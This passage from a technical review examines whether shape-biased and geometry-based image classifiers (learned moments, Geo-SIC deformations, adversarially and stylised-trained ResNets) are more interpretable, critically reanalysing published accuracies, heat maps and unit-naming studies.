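$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w_k^c\, m_k$$

For example, suppose a feature map that responds to ears has two cells, one above the other, with a value of 2 in the cell containing the ear and 0 in the other. If the basis is 3 in the upper cell and 1 in the lower, the moment is (3 × 2)/2 = 3 for an ear at the top and (1 × 2)/2 = 1 for an ear at the bottom. Ordinary averaging would give 1 in both cases, so only the moment depends on the ear's position.

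The affine adjustment is similar to the classical method of measuring positions from an object's centroid. The centroid has a fixed formula, but here a trained network chooses a grid for every map in every picture. Singh and colleagues point out in their supplement that each picture therefore has its own set of bases, so the 17th moment of one picture isn't quite the same measurement as the 17th moment of another.

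### What the accuracy shows about the geometry

Singh and colleagues compared their network with standard ResNets and with an unpooled baseline. The baseline also keeps a grid of 32 × 32 cells throughout, but it doesn't multiply the features by coordinate bases. These are the accuracies on ImageNet:

| Architecture | Standard | Unpooled baseline | With learned moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.23% | 68.42% | 72.36% |
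| ResNet-34 | 74.58% | 73.34% | 75.63% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.92% | not reported | 77.06% |

The baseline controls for the finer grid and most of the extra computation. For ResNet-18, adding the geometric part improved on this baseline by almost four points, so that part affects the network's predictions. The network with the geometric part was about one point better than the standard ResNet-18, but it used more than five times as many operations per picture (10.27 billion against 1.82 billion).

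It's less clear that the gain comes from geometry. Because the baseline does no shrinking, each of its cells draws on a smaller part of the picture than a cell in a standard ResNet. Moments combine information from the whole picture, so another way of sharing information between distant cells might have helped as much. The network with moments also has two million more weights than the baseline.

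Another experiment shows more clearly what the affine adjustment does. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, Singh and colleagues used 1 × 1 filters in every layer except the first, so after that layer neighbouring cells could exchange information only through the moments and the adjusted grid. The adjustment raised accuracy from 66.6% with a fixed grid to 70.56%. But removing it also removed over a third of the network's weights, which may explain some of the difference.

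The results don't support a strong version of Singh and colleagues' claim that the network is invariant to changes in an object's orientation. If the adjustment had made the network largely insensitive to orientation, its lead over the standard network should grow on rotated pictures. Instead, the ResNet-18 version's lead shrank from 3.25 points on ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures (80.60% against 77.35%) to 0.80 points on pictures rotated by up to 90 degrees (73.45% against 72.65%).

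The ResNet-50 version of the network also did better on ImageNet images with distortions such as fog and blur, with a mean corruption error of 71.74%, compared with 74.97% for the standard ResNet-50. Blur destroys fine texture, so the improvement would make sense if the network relied more on shape. But Singh and colleagues left the unpooled baseline out of this comparison, so the finer grid could be responsible. They present their design as a remedy for the preference for texture but don't report a cue-conflict test, which would show directly whether that preference changed.

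### One heat map for every class

Singh and colleagues base their claim of better interpretability mainly on a heat map:

$$V(x,y) = \sum_k m_k\, g_k(x,y)\, f_k(x,y)$$

It multiplies each map by its own moment, so the maps with the largest moments dominate. Because the class weights $w_k^c$ don't appear in the formula, the resulting map for a given picture is the same for "tabby cat", "sofa" and the other 998 classes, and it can't show why the network chose one class over another.

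A small change gives a map that does depend on the class. Substituting the definition of the moment into the formula for the logit gives

$$y^c - b^c = \sum_k w_k^c\, \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{x,y} g_k(x,y)\, f_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{x,y} M^c(x,y)$$

where

$$M^c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c\, g_k(x,y)\, f_k(x,y)$$

Replacing each moment $m_k$ in $V$ with the class weight $w_k^c$ gives a map whose average over all cells is exactly the logit minus its constant. Computing this map requires no gradients or masking. The average of $V$ itself is the sum of the squared moments, which measures how strongly the maps respond overall.

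The two maps can give opposite impressions. Suppose a picture has two cells, one with a cat's ear and one with a sofa. The product $g_k f_k$ of the first channel is 4 at the ear and 0 at the sofa, so its moment is 2. The second channel's product is 0 at the ear and 6 at the sofa, so its moment is 3. The weights of the two channels are 2 and −0.5 for "cat", and −1 and 1 for "sofa". With the constants set to zero, the maps are:

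| Map | Ear | Sofa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V$, for every class | 8 | 18 | 13 |
| $M$ for "cat" | 8 | −3 | 2.5 |
| $M$ for "sofa" | −4 | 6 | 1 |

The network predicts "cat" because 2.5 is more than 1, yet $V$ is brightest over the sofa. The map for "cat" shows that the ear raised the "cat" score and the sofa lowered it.

Because $V$ leaves out the class weights, it also fails the first step of the randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues. Randomising the last layer would scramble the predictions but leave $V$ unchanged.

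The exact sum also holds for a standard ResNet's Grad-CAM map before the method removes negative values, so it isn't a special benefit of geometry. But the network with moments divides the logit among 1,024 cells, compared with 64 in a standard ResNet for pictures of this size.

Like Grad-CAM, $M^c$ is exact only for the last step. We can write down how the network combines $g_k$ and $f_k$, but this doesn't explain what $f_k$ detects, because $f_k$ is itself the output of a deep network.

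### Did position affect the logit?

The formula for the moments does allow a more specific check. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive if both factors tend to be high in the same cells. With a bar for the average over all cells, each moment is

$$m_k = \bar g_k\, \bar f_k + \mathrm{cov}(g_k, f_k)$$

In the earlier ear example, the averages are 2 and 1, so the first term, their product, is 2 wherever the ear is. The second term, the covariance, is +1 with the ear at the top and −1 with it at the bottom, so the moments are 3 and 1. The first term therefore reflects how much of a feature the picture contains, and the second reflects where it is.

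Multiplying both terms by the class weights and adding them up splits the whole logit in the same way:

$$y^c - b^c = \sum_k w_k^c\, \bar g_k\, \bar f_k + \sum_k w_k^c\, \mathrm{cov}(g_k, f_k)$$

If the second sum were nearly equal for "cat" and "dog", the position of the features in the final maps would have contributed little to the choice between them. Singh and colleagues don't report this split, although computing it for a trained network takes only a few lines of code. It would show whether the part of the design that makes it "geometric" affected a particular label in the final step. It would not settle whether the network used shape, because the earlier layers may already have recorded the arrangement of the parts in $f_k$.

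### Crisp maps and available outlines

Singh and colleagues contrast the crisp object shapes in their maps of $V$ with Grad-CAM's blobs. The two kinds of map differ in resolution, in the network they come from and in whether they concern a particular class, so we can't tell from this comparison why the maps of $V$ are crisper.

The unpooled baseline's maps also have 32 × 32 cells. Singh and colleagues combine them using weights from the averaged features, apparently without class weights. The resulting maps were better than the blobs but still diffuse, so the finer grid probably explains only part of the crispness, and the geometric design seems to contribute too. Singh and colleagues compared all of these maps only by eye.

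Other results confirm that the features contain a lot of information about outlines. Singh and colleagues reused their network for segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or the background. With a very simple output layer, its predicted regions overlapped the correct ones by 78.43% on a standard benchmark, compared with 68.59% for a ResNet-50. With a more elaborate output layer, the gap shrank to 1.5 points. *Deep Geometric Moments Promote Shape Consistency in Text-to-3D Generation* (2024) uses the same features to keep a generated 3D object consistent from different sides, because these features highlight outlines more robustly than ordinary edge maps.

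Both uses show that another program can recover the outline from these features, but the classifier's last layer may still give more weight to something else, as seems to happen in ResNet-50 on cue-conflict images.

Singh and colleagues also say that viewing the maps at every level gives "much better-debugging capability". The early maps are noisy, and the object stands out from the background only at higher levels. They don't test, in the paper or its supplement, whether seeing every level helps anyone find a bug or predict what the network will do. The supplement adds more heat maps but no faithfulness tests.

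### Shape as a deformation

Geo-SIC, a network by Wang and Zhang, represents shape as the deformation needed to make a template match the image. For a brain scan, the template is an average brain, and the deformation shows where a patient's tissue has shrunk or where the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, have grown. The deformation covers the brain's interior, so it captures changes there that an outline would miss.

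The deformation has to be smooth and invertible, so that it never tears the brain, folds it over or pushes two points into one. To guarantee this, the program works with a velocity field, which assigns an arrow to every point for the direction and speed of its movement. Every point then drifts along the arrows for one unit of time:

$$\frac{d\phi_t(x)}{dt} = v(\phi_t(x)), \qquad \phi_0(x) = x$$

Here $\phi_t(x)$ is the position at time t of the point that started at x. Suppose a ventricle extends from 4 to 6 along a line, and the velocity is v(x) = 0.693 (x − 5). Points move away from 5, and those further away move faster. After one unit of time, every distance from 5 has doubled, so the ventricle extends from 3 to 7. Reversing the velocity for another unit of time shrinks the ventricle back to its original size.

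In this example the arrows stay the same throughout. In Geo-SIC they change over time, but the initial arrows determine all the later ones, so the initial velocity field describes the entire deformation. A doctor could see from a plot of this field that the arrows point outwards around the ventricles.

The program finds the arrows by looking for a deformation that makes the template's brightness match the scan's, which limits what they can show. Where the tissue is evenly bright, the scan doesn't show which point moved where, so the arrows there depend mostly on the requirement that they vary smoothly. A tumour with no counterpart in the template could also appear as a deformation of healthy tissue. Wang and Zhang leave such changes in appearance to future work.

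### Where the deformation enters the decision

Geo-SIC learns the templates, the deformations and the classifier together. For a picture $I$ of class j with template $I_j$, the loss that training tries to reduce is, apart from a penalty on the network's weights,

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\| I_j \circ \phi^{-1} - I \|^2 + (Lv, v) - \lambda \log p_j$$

The first term is large if the bent template doesn't match the picture. The second uses an operator $L$ that emphasises rapid changes, so it is large if the velocity field $v$ is uneven. The third is large if the network gives the correct class a low probability $p_j$. The constants $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between the three terms.

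The geometric part has an encoder, which compresses the input into features, and a decoder, which turns those features into the velocity field. The classifier combines the encoder's features with features from an ordinary image network such as a ResNet-18. The velocity field, whose arrows a doctor can read, is therefore a second output computed from some of the features the classifier uses, not an input to the classifier.

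The features can contain information that the classifier uses but the decoder doesn't. The encoder takes pixels as input, so it could also encode brightness or texture, and in joint training the third term of the loss rewards this if it improves the labels. The arrows would then look the same, but the label would depend partly on something they don't show.

### Drawings and brain scans

Wang and Zhang tested Geo-SIC on 50,000 simple drawings in five classes (circle, cloud, envelope, square and triangle) and on 373 brain scans of people with and without dementia. They compared it with image-only networks and with two-step versions, which learn the deformations first and treat them as fixed inputs to the classifier. These are the accuracies:

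| Model | Drawings, ResNet-18 | Scans, ResNet-18 | Scans, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.875 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| Two-step | 0.911 | 0.833 | 0.865 |
| Geo-SIC | 0.935 | 0.873 | 0.852 |

Adding geometric features helped in every column. Training everything together helped further with ResNet-18, but with VGG19 the two-step model was slightly more accurate on the scans. Geo-SIC still ranked those scans better by likelihood of dementia, with an area under the curve of 0.930 compared with 0.880.

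The two-step model's geometric features come from a network that was not trained to predict class labels, so there is less reason to suspect that they contain hidden information about the class. This is an advantage for explanation that these numbers don't measure. Some of Geo-SIC's extra accuracy could come from such hidden information in its own features.

The scan results are also less certain than their three decimal places imply. Wang and Zhang tested on 15% of the scans, or about 56, so each scan accounts for 1.8 percentage points. Geo-SIC leads the two-step ResNet-18 by about two scans, and with VGG19 it trails by less than one.

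A more serious problem is that the 373 scans come from only 150 people. The main paper describes a split by images and doesn't say whether each person's scans were kept together. If the split was random and someone with two scans had one in the test set, there was a 70% chance that the other was in the training set. For someone with three scans, the chance that at least one of the other two was in the training set was 91%. People's brains differ in shape, so a network could partly recognise the person and repeat the diagnosis it had learned. This could inflate the accuracy of every model in the table, perhaps more so for those with detailed geometric features.

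Each of the five classes of drawings has its own template, but the main paper doesn't say which template the program bends for a new drawing, whose class is unknown. If it used the template of the correct class, the input would partly reveal that class. This problem doesn't seem to affect the scans, because Wang and Zhang describe a single template for people with and without dementia.

Hossain and Zhang (2025) repeated the comparison in *CoRLD* on 2,219 brain images from four groups, ranging from healthy people to patients with Alzheimer's disease. Geo-SIC beat the image-only networks by 2.3 to 8.4 points, depending on the network. This result makes it more likely that the gain in accuracy is real, although it isn't an independent replication because Zhang also worked on the original comparison.

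CoRLD, their new model, is another reason to use the term "shape features" carefully. Its encoder receives only the scan, and the template is used only in the training loss. A classifier using only the encoder's features was 83.78% accurate, compared with 80.28% for an image-only ResNet. Without an extra training objective that pulls features of the same class together, accuracy was 80.78%, and it fell to 78.98% when the encoder also received the template. So the features became more useful for diagnosis when the researchers removed the direct comparison with a template and added information about the labels. The features may describe the anatomy better as a result, or they may simply encode the diagnosis in some other way, and accuracy alone can't show which.

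### Geometry that a network has but barely uses

Later work from the same group gives the clearest evidence that a network can have geometric features without relying on them. In *Invariant Shape Representation Learning For Image Classification*, Hossain, Ma and colleagues (2024) coloured 3,000 drawings of circles, squares and triangles. The colour matched the label for 80% of the pictures in one training set and 90% in another, but for only 10% in the test set, so a network that relied on colour would do badly on the test.

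They trained networks with and without deformation features. They also tried a training method called invariant risk minimisation, which compares the two training sets and penalises a network if its classifier isn't the best one for both. Because colour is more reliable in one set than in the other, the penalty discourages the network from using it. These are the accuracies with a ResNet:

| Training | Image features only | Image and deformation features |
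|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.67% | 52.22% |
| With the penalty | 71.11% | 87.56% |

With ordinary training, the deformation features added only 3.6 points, although the drawings differ in exactly the property those features describe. The network continued to rely on colour, which was an easier cue. When the penalty discouraged this shortcut, the same kind of features added 16.5 points.

Hossain and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 25% of the drawings, so a network that used only the drawn shape should agree with the labels about 75% of the time. The accuracy of 87.56% is therefore puzzling, unless they scored the test in some other way. The difference between the two rows is still large enough to be informative, but the experiment is worth repeating with a clearer account of the test labels.

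Real scans show a similar effect, though less consistently. In *Learning to Unify Deformable Shape and Texture Representations for Cardiac Video Classification*, Hossain and Zhang (2026) looked for signs of scarring in 510 MRI videos of beating hearts. With one of their two methods of computing deformations, a classifier using only deformation features was 80.9% accurate, while a ResNet using only image features was 76.4% accurate. Simply joining the two sets of features also gave 76.4%, so adding the deformation features did not improve on the image features alone. With the other method, joining the features was more accurate than using the deformation features alone, for all four image networks.

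Their own model, ShapeFuse, reached 88.8% with the ResNet and the first method. It keeps the deformation encoder fixed while it trains the classifier, which prevents the labels from influencing those features. It then combines the two kinds of features with a learned gate:

$$z = g \odot s + (1-g) \odot t$$

Here $s$ contains the shape features, $t$ contains the texture features, each value of the gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ denotes element-wise multiplication. Hossain and Zhang use the gate's values, which were centred slightly below 0.5, to assess how much each kind of feature contributes.

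This comes closer to measuring use than a heat map does, but it can still mislead. If the gate is 0.5, the shape feature is 0.2 and the texture feature is 2, texture contributes ten times as much to the sum as shape. Several later layers may then amplify or suppress the result. The two kinds of features are also already mixed, because an earlier attention step added texture information to $s$ and shape information to $t$. A more direct test would replace one patient's deformation features with another's before that step, leave the image features unchanged and measure how much the output changes.

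### Explanations of a deformation-based decision

Geo-SIC computes a deformation that people can inspect, but Wang and Zhang instead explain the network's labels with Grad-CAM, which also works on networks without built-in geometry. They report that Geo-SIC's heat maps follow the drawn shapes better than those of ordinary networks, and that on brain scans the maps align fairly well with structures such as the ventricles, which matter for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease.

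That is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness, because Wang and Zhang don't test whether changing the ventricle changes the label. The group's three later papers don't include a faithfulness test or a user study either. Two of them again present activation maps for readers to judge by eye, and Hossain and colleagues list interpretability among topics for future work.

The experiments with noise give a little more evidence about what the network uses. Wang and Zhang added small brightness changes designed to cause errors, and Geo-SIC remained about 10 points more accurate on average than an ordinary VGG19. This is consistent with the network relying partly on geometry, since such changes barely move any structure. But the paper doesn't make clear whether they designed the noise separately for each network, which matters because noise designed for one network usually harms another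 less.

Deformations would make a stronger test fairly easy. A researcher could take a healthy person's scan, add outward arrows around the ventricles and warp the scan to match. Warping moves existing brightness values without adding new tissue, so the result should look more natural than a scan with a grey patch over it. If the score for dementia rose as the ventricles grew, the label would depend on their size, at least for that scan. Applying the same amount of warping to a region the disease doesn't affect would show whether the network was only reacting to the editing.

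## Does training a network to prefer shape make it easier to interpret?

Training a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted version of ImageNet, makes it prefer shape. Its architecture stays the same, so it still doesn't compute a length, a pose or a deformation that someone could read. Any gain in interpretability would have to appear in what its units respond to, in its heat maps or in how well people can predict its answers.

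The evidence on units mostly suggests that training a network to prefer shape does not make them easier to interpret. Heat maps look better after some kinds of training, but this may be because the network has become less sensitive to small changes in the image, whether or not it uses shape to recognise objects.

### Giving units a name

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced an automatic way to name what a unit responds to. It uses Broden, a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand concepts in six categories: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

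1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's feature map.
2. Find the value that the map exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the region above that value. Call this region $M_k$.
4. For each concept c, whose labelled region is $L_c$, add up the overlaps over the dataset and compute the intersection over union:

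$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

5. If the highest score is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

The threshold is low. Suppose a unit's marked regions and the dogs in the dataset each cover 1,000 pixels and overlap by 100. The score is 100/1,900, or 0.053, so the unit counts as a dog detector although 90% of its strong responses are outside the dogs. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

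Human raters also judged whether the names fit. For the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names written by people. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. People could describe many of the early units, but Broden often had no suitable word for them.

The number of detectors measures how easy individual units are to interpret, and it can change while the network's decisions stay the same. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those units. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units, even though a following layer can undo the mixing exactly, so the network would still give every image the same label.

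### Four versions of ResNet-50

In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) applied this method to four ResNet-50s. One had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to make it misclassify them.

| Training | Shape bias | Units matched to concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 22.2% | Baseline for comparison |
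| Adversarial, on ImageNet | 70.4% | More colours and textures, fewer objects and parts |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81.4% | More colours and textures, fewer objects and parts |
| Stylized-ImageNet, then ImageNet | 20.3% | Fewer textures, more objects and parts than before the second step |

Adversarial training, which biases networks towards shape, shifted their units towards detecting colours and textures rather than parts such as heads, legs and wheels. In ResNet-50, about 10% of the 3,904 channels tested switched to detecting colours or textures; the ordinary version had 127 colour detectors. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training increased colour detectors by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, while object detectors fell by 20% and part detectors by 26%.

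After being trained to prefer shape, AlexNet lost 30 dog detectors, 13 cat detectors and 11 person detectors. It gained 40 detectors for sky and 12 for ceilings, which is odd because neither has a characteristic outline.

One result, however, suggests that adversarial training makes units easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues counted how many concepts each AlexNet unit matched at a very low threshold of 0.01. The average fell from 26.07 to 22.43 after adversarial training, so units responded to a slightly narrower range of concepts. Their example images for units named "striped" are also more uniform in the adversarially trained network, whereas some of the ordinary network's "striped" units also respond to dog faces.

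Further training on ordinary photographs reversed both the shape bias and the loss of object detectors in the fourth ResNet-50, so the two appear linked. But that training also changed other things that could explain the loss. The two shape-biased networks are much less accurate on ordinary photographs, at 57.9% for the adversarially trained one and about 60% for the one trained on stylised pictures, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. A network that is worse at recognising dogs may simply have fewer units that respond to dogs. Broden also consists of ordinary images, whereas the second of these networks was trained only on stylised ones. Repeating the test with stylised Broden images would show how much of the loss comes from this mismatch.

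### Texture units that help to recognise shapes

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the names describe what the units do. They set one channel at a time to zero and ran the network on cue-conflict images. A channel's Shape score is the number of images the network had labelled by shape but labelled differently once the channel was set to zero. Its Texture score is the same count for images the network had labelled by texture.

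One AlexNet unit was named "spiralled", after a texture in Broden, but the images that activated it most included car wheels and clocks. Switching it off changed 18 decisions based on shape and 22 based on texture. On average, the texture units in the ordinary AlexNet had Texture scores almost twice as high as their Shape scores, while those in the adversarially trained AlexNet had about equal scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that the ordinary network's texture units are strongly biased towards texture and that the adversarially trained network's are generalists.

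The raw counts don't quite support that conclusion. The ordinary AlexNet follows texture about 2.8 times as often as shape, so it has more texture decisions to change. If switching off a unit changed the same share of each kind of decision, its Texture score would be about 2.8 times its Shape score. A ratio just under two means that switching off these "texture" units changed a larger share of the shape decisions. For the "spiralled" unit, the share of shape decisions changed was more than twice the share of texture decisions. In the adversarially trained AlexNet, shape decisions outnumber texture decisions by about 1.9 to 1, so equal scores mean that switching off units changed a larger share of the texture decisions.

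The names given to units are a poor guide to what the units contribute. Chen and colleagues recommend relabelling Broden's concepts and adding simple patterns such as single lines and silhouettes. Broden has 47 textures but no category for outlines, so a unit that responds to a curved edge can only score well if some texture, part or object contains such edges. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will score badly if its concept is missing from the dataset, even if people would understand that concept. They also mention a GoogLeNet unit that responds to jets and to white ellipsoids, and a person might call what these have in common a shape.

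People can easily understand a curve or a stripe, so the fall in object detectors doesn't show that the units are harder to understand. But it does count against the more specific hope that a shape-biased network would contain ready-made units for an object and its parts. Without those units, a person would have to work out how the network combines hundreds of simple patterns to recognize a cat.

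### Recovering the object's outline

A network could represent an outline across many units even if no single unit matches it. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) looked for this kind of representation, using "shape" to mean an object's silhouette.

The study first estimated how much of a layer responds to shape and how much to texture. It used photographs repainted in five textures each, so that a pair of images could share a shape (the same photograph in different textures) or a texture (different photographs in the same texture). If a unit's responses correlate strongly across pairs with the same shape, the unit carries information about shape. The method adds up these correlations and uses the totals to divide the layer's 2,048 units among shape, texture and everything else.

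An ordinary ResNet-50 had an estimated 349 shape units and 692 texture units, while one trained on Stylized-ImageNet had 536 shape units and 477 texture units. These counts come from estimated proportions, so they don't identify which units encode shape. A BagNet that sees patches of only 9 × 9 pixels still got 276 shape units, although it can't see the outline of a whole object. Because the scale doesn't start at zero, the increase of 187 shape units between the two ResNets is more informative than the total of 536.

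Islam and colleagues then froze each network and trained small readouts of three convolutional layers on its final features, one to separate the object from the background and another to predict the class of every pixel. The table gives the average intersection over union between the predicted and correct regions, in percent, for ResNet-50s.

| Training | Object, ordinary photos | Class, ordinary photos | Object, stylised photos | Class, stylised photos |
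|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.8 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 76.4 | 53.7 | 60.3 | 26.4 |
| Both, then ImageNet | 77.8 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 9.0 |

Training for shape didn't make outlines easier to recover from ordinary photographs. The network that prefers texture gave the best outlines there, with a score of 79.8. That is close to the 82.2 that a ResNet-50 reached with the whole network trained for the task, and well above the 58.0 for a network with random weights. Training for shape did help on stylised photographs, but even there the readout was far better at finding the object than at identifying its class.

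Islam and colleagues give the example of a picture that the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet correctly labels "bird". The readout recovers only part of the bird's silhouette and assigns the class "bird" to only part of the animal. They conclude that the network can classify a shape without encoding all of it. This fits Doshi and colleagues' finding with visual anagrams that training on stylised pictures barely improved networks' use of the whole arrangement of parts.

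The network may still represent the missing part of the silhouette, because the readout for this picture had only one layer, and a readout that simple can miss an outline that the network represents. Using the same features from the ordinary ResNet-50, a one-layer readout recovered the object with a score of 70.6 and a three-layer readout scored 79.8. A one-layer readout reached 77.3 when it could also use features from earlier in the network. Even a successful readout doesn't show that the label depends on the outline.

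### Asking people what a unit responds to

People can judge the units themselves, without a list of concepts. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They had to choose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activated the unit more. Random guessing would be correct half the time. A person can do this by noticing stripes, a colour or a curve, whether or not Broden includes a label for it.

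The example images were either photographs or synthetic pictures. A program makes a synthetic picture by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to increase the unit's response.

The study covered about 84 units from each of nine models. The models included GoogLeNet, several ResNets and related CNNs, a ConvNeXt, a vision transformer and two CLIP models, and one was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. More than 1,900 people took part, and 30 different participants judged each unit. Zimmermann and colleagues had 76,000 responses after excluding people who failed attention checks or broke other rules.

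When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Units were no more interpretable in models that were more accurate, or in models that scored higher on a benchmark of how closely their decisions match people's.

The benchmark for human-like decisions doesn't show whether a preference for shape helps, because it doesn't isolate shape bias from the other ways in which people differ from standard networks. Zimmermann and colleagues also don't report shape bias for any of the nine models. Other studies give a rough idea of it. Ordinary ResNet-50s score about 22% and GoogLeNets 25% to 31%, while one adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 70% and a CLIP model about 60%. None of the nine models was trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

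The most useful comparison is between two ResNet-50s with the same architecture, one of which was adversarially trained. When shown synthetic pictures, people understood the adversarially trained network's units significantly better than the other's. It also beat every other model except GoogLeNet on these pictures. GoogLeNet strongly prefers texture, so a network's units can do well on this test without a preference for shape. The advantage of adversarial training may come from the synthetic pictures themselves, because following the gradient in an ordinary network easily produces noise that activates the unit but means nothing to a person. Ordinary photographs were far more helpful than synthetic pictures, even for the adversarially trained network.

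An 80% success rate also overstates how well people understood the units. For an ordinary ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50, the researchers replaced the most extreme new photographs with ones near the top and bottom 1% of responses. Success dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic pictures. People could recognise what causes a unit's most extreme responses but had much more trouble with its less extreme ones. Network Dissection has a similar limitation because it uses only the top 0.5% of responses.

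### Adversarial training and cleaner heat maps

Heat maps provide more favourable evidence. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared heat maps of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on clean and altered images, and tested the networks' accuracy on images with damaged textures or shapes. They report that the two kinds of network respond to dramatically different features and that adversarial training makes networks more shape-biased. Chen and colleagues later confirmed the increase in shape bias on ImageNet, and cite earlier work showing that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look much smoother.

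It is tempting to connect the two findings and say that the maps are cleaner because the network looks at shape. But adversarial training gives a direct reason for cleaner gradients that has nothing to do with shape. It looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\Delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability, and Δ is the alteration to image x that does the most damage within a size limit ε. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a small alteration changes the loss by about g · Δ. The worst alteration points in the same direction as g and raises the loss by about

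$$\epsilon\,\|g\|$$

The training therefore penalises long gradients. Suppose the gradient is 1 at each of four pixels on an object and 0.2 at each of 100 background pixels that are only weakly related to the label. The squares add up to 4 for each group, so the gradient's length is √8, or about 2.83. If the network stops using the background pixels, the length falls to 2, and the worst alteration does 29% less damage. A heat map of the gradient then shows the object without the 100 faint dots in the background.

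This calculation is the same whether the four pixels show the object's outline or its fur. A network that recognised striped circles only by their stripes could have an equally clean heat map after adversarial training.

Adversarial training may still encourage a preference for shape, because a small alteration can hide a faint texture more easily than a large, high-contrast outline. In that case robustness would cause both the cleaner maps and the shape bias, and neither would explain the other. Chen and colleagues' filter measurements also suggest that shape bias can increase without the filters becoming smoother. After adversarial training, average roughness fell from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet, but it rose slightly, from 18.4 to 20.0, in ResNet-50, which had the largest increase in shape bias of the three.

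Cleaner maps are also not necessarily more faithful. If an ordinary network responds to a hundred background pixels, a noisy map of that response is accurate. The adversarially trained network might have a simpler explanation because it does something simpler, which would be a real gain. Showing this requires a test such as deletion or a controlled change of shape, as well as the maps.

### When stylised training helps for another reason

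Testing whether shape bias causes a benefit requires networks in which shape bias varies separately from the other effects of training. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) built such networks in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, to study robustness rather than interpretability. Networks trained on stylised pictures cope better with noise, blur, frost and similar damage, and people often credited this to their shape bias.

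Mummadi and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes, adding various altered images to the ordinary photographs: stylised photographs, edge maps (which keep the outlines and remove the texture), edge maps repainted in the style of paintings, and blends of the repainted edge maps with the original photographs. All the networks were about 87% accurate on undamaged photographs. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network labelled by shape or by texture, and its average accuracy on damaged photographs.

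| Added training images | Shape | Texture | Accuracy on damaged photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photos | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photos | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photos | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps raised the number of shape answers from 11 to 46 but made the network slightly worse on damaged photographs. Training on the blended images gave the best accuracy, with only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the varied styles made the networks robust and that the increase in shape bias was a by-product. The cue-conflict set is small, but they report similar findings with 200 classes and several other architectures.

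The same mistake is possible with heat maps. If a network trained on stylised pictures had better heat maps than an ordinary one, the varied styles could be responsible rather than its preference for shape. Comparing it with the network trained on edge maps would be a much better test, because the edge-map network prefers shape without being robust to damage. All of these networks are also about equally accurate on ordinary photographs, which would avoid one of the problems with comparing object detectors across the four ResNet-50s.

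Another experiment from the same study suggests why the units might change so little. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs, kept its filters fixed, and trained only its normalisation layers on stylised pictures. These layers scale and shift the values in each feature map. The number of shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400, so the ordinary network evidently already had filters that could support shape decisions but gave them little weight. Islam and colleagues found a compatible result in ResNet-50. Training on Stylized-ImageNet left the estimated share of shape units at 12.5% in the first stage and raised it from 17.0% to 26.2% in the last. A person who inspected the early layers would find much the same patterns in the network that prefers texture and the one that prefers shape.

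### Training on what an infant sees

A more recent method imitates how human sight develops. Newborns see blurred images with little colour and can't detect faint contrasts. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) used measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 to set a training schedule. Training starts with blurred, almost grey images stripped of weak contrasts and gradually moves to normal ones.

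On a dataset of 1.5 million images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34. The strongest version of the schedule raised it to 0.90, which is within the human range. A milder version reached 0.70 and also raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%, so a network can prefer shape without losing accuracy. Most of the effect came from limiting contrast, which alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, while blur alone gave 0.41. The contrast step splits an image into waves of different widths and removes the weak ones. Lu and colleagues argue that the remaining waves mainly carry the object's overall structure.

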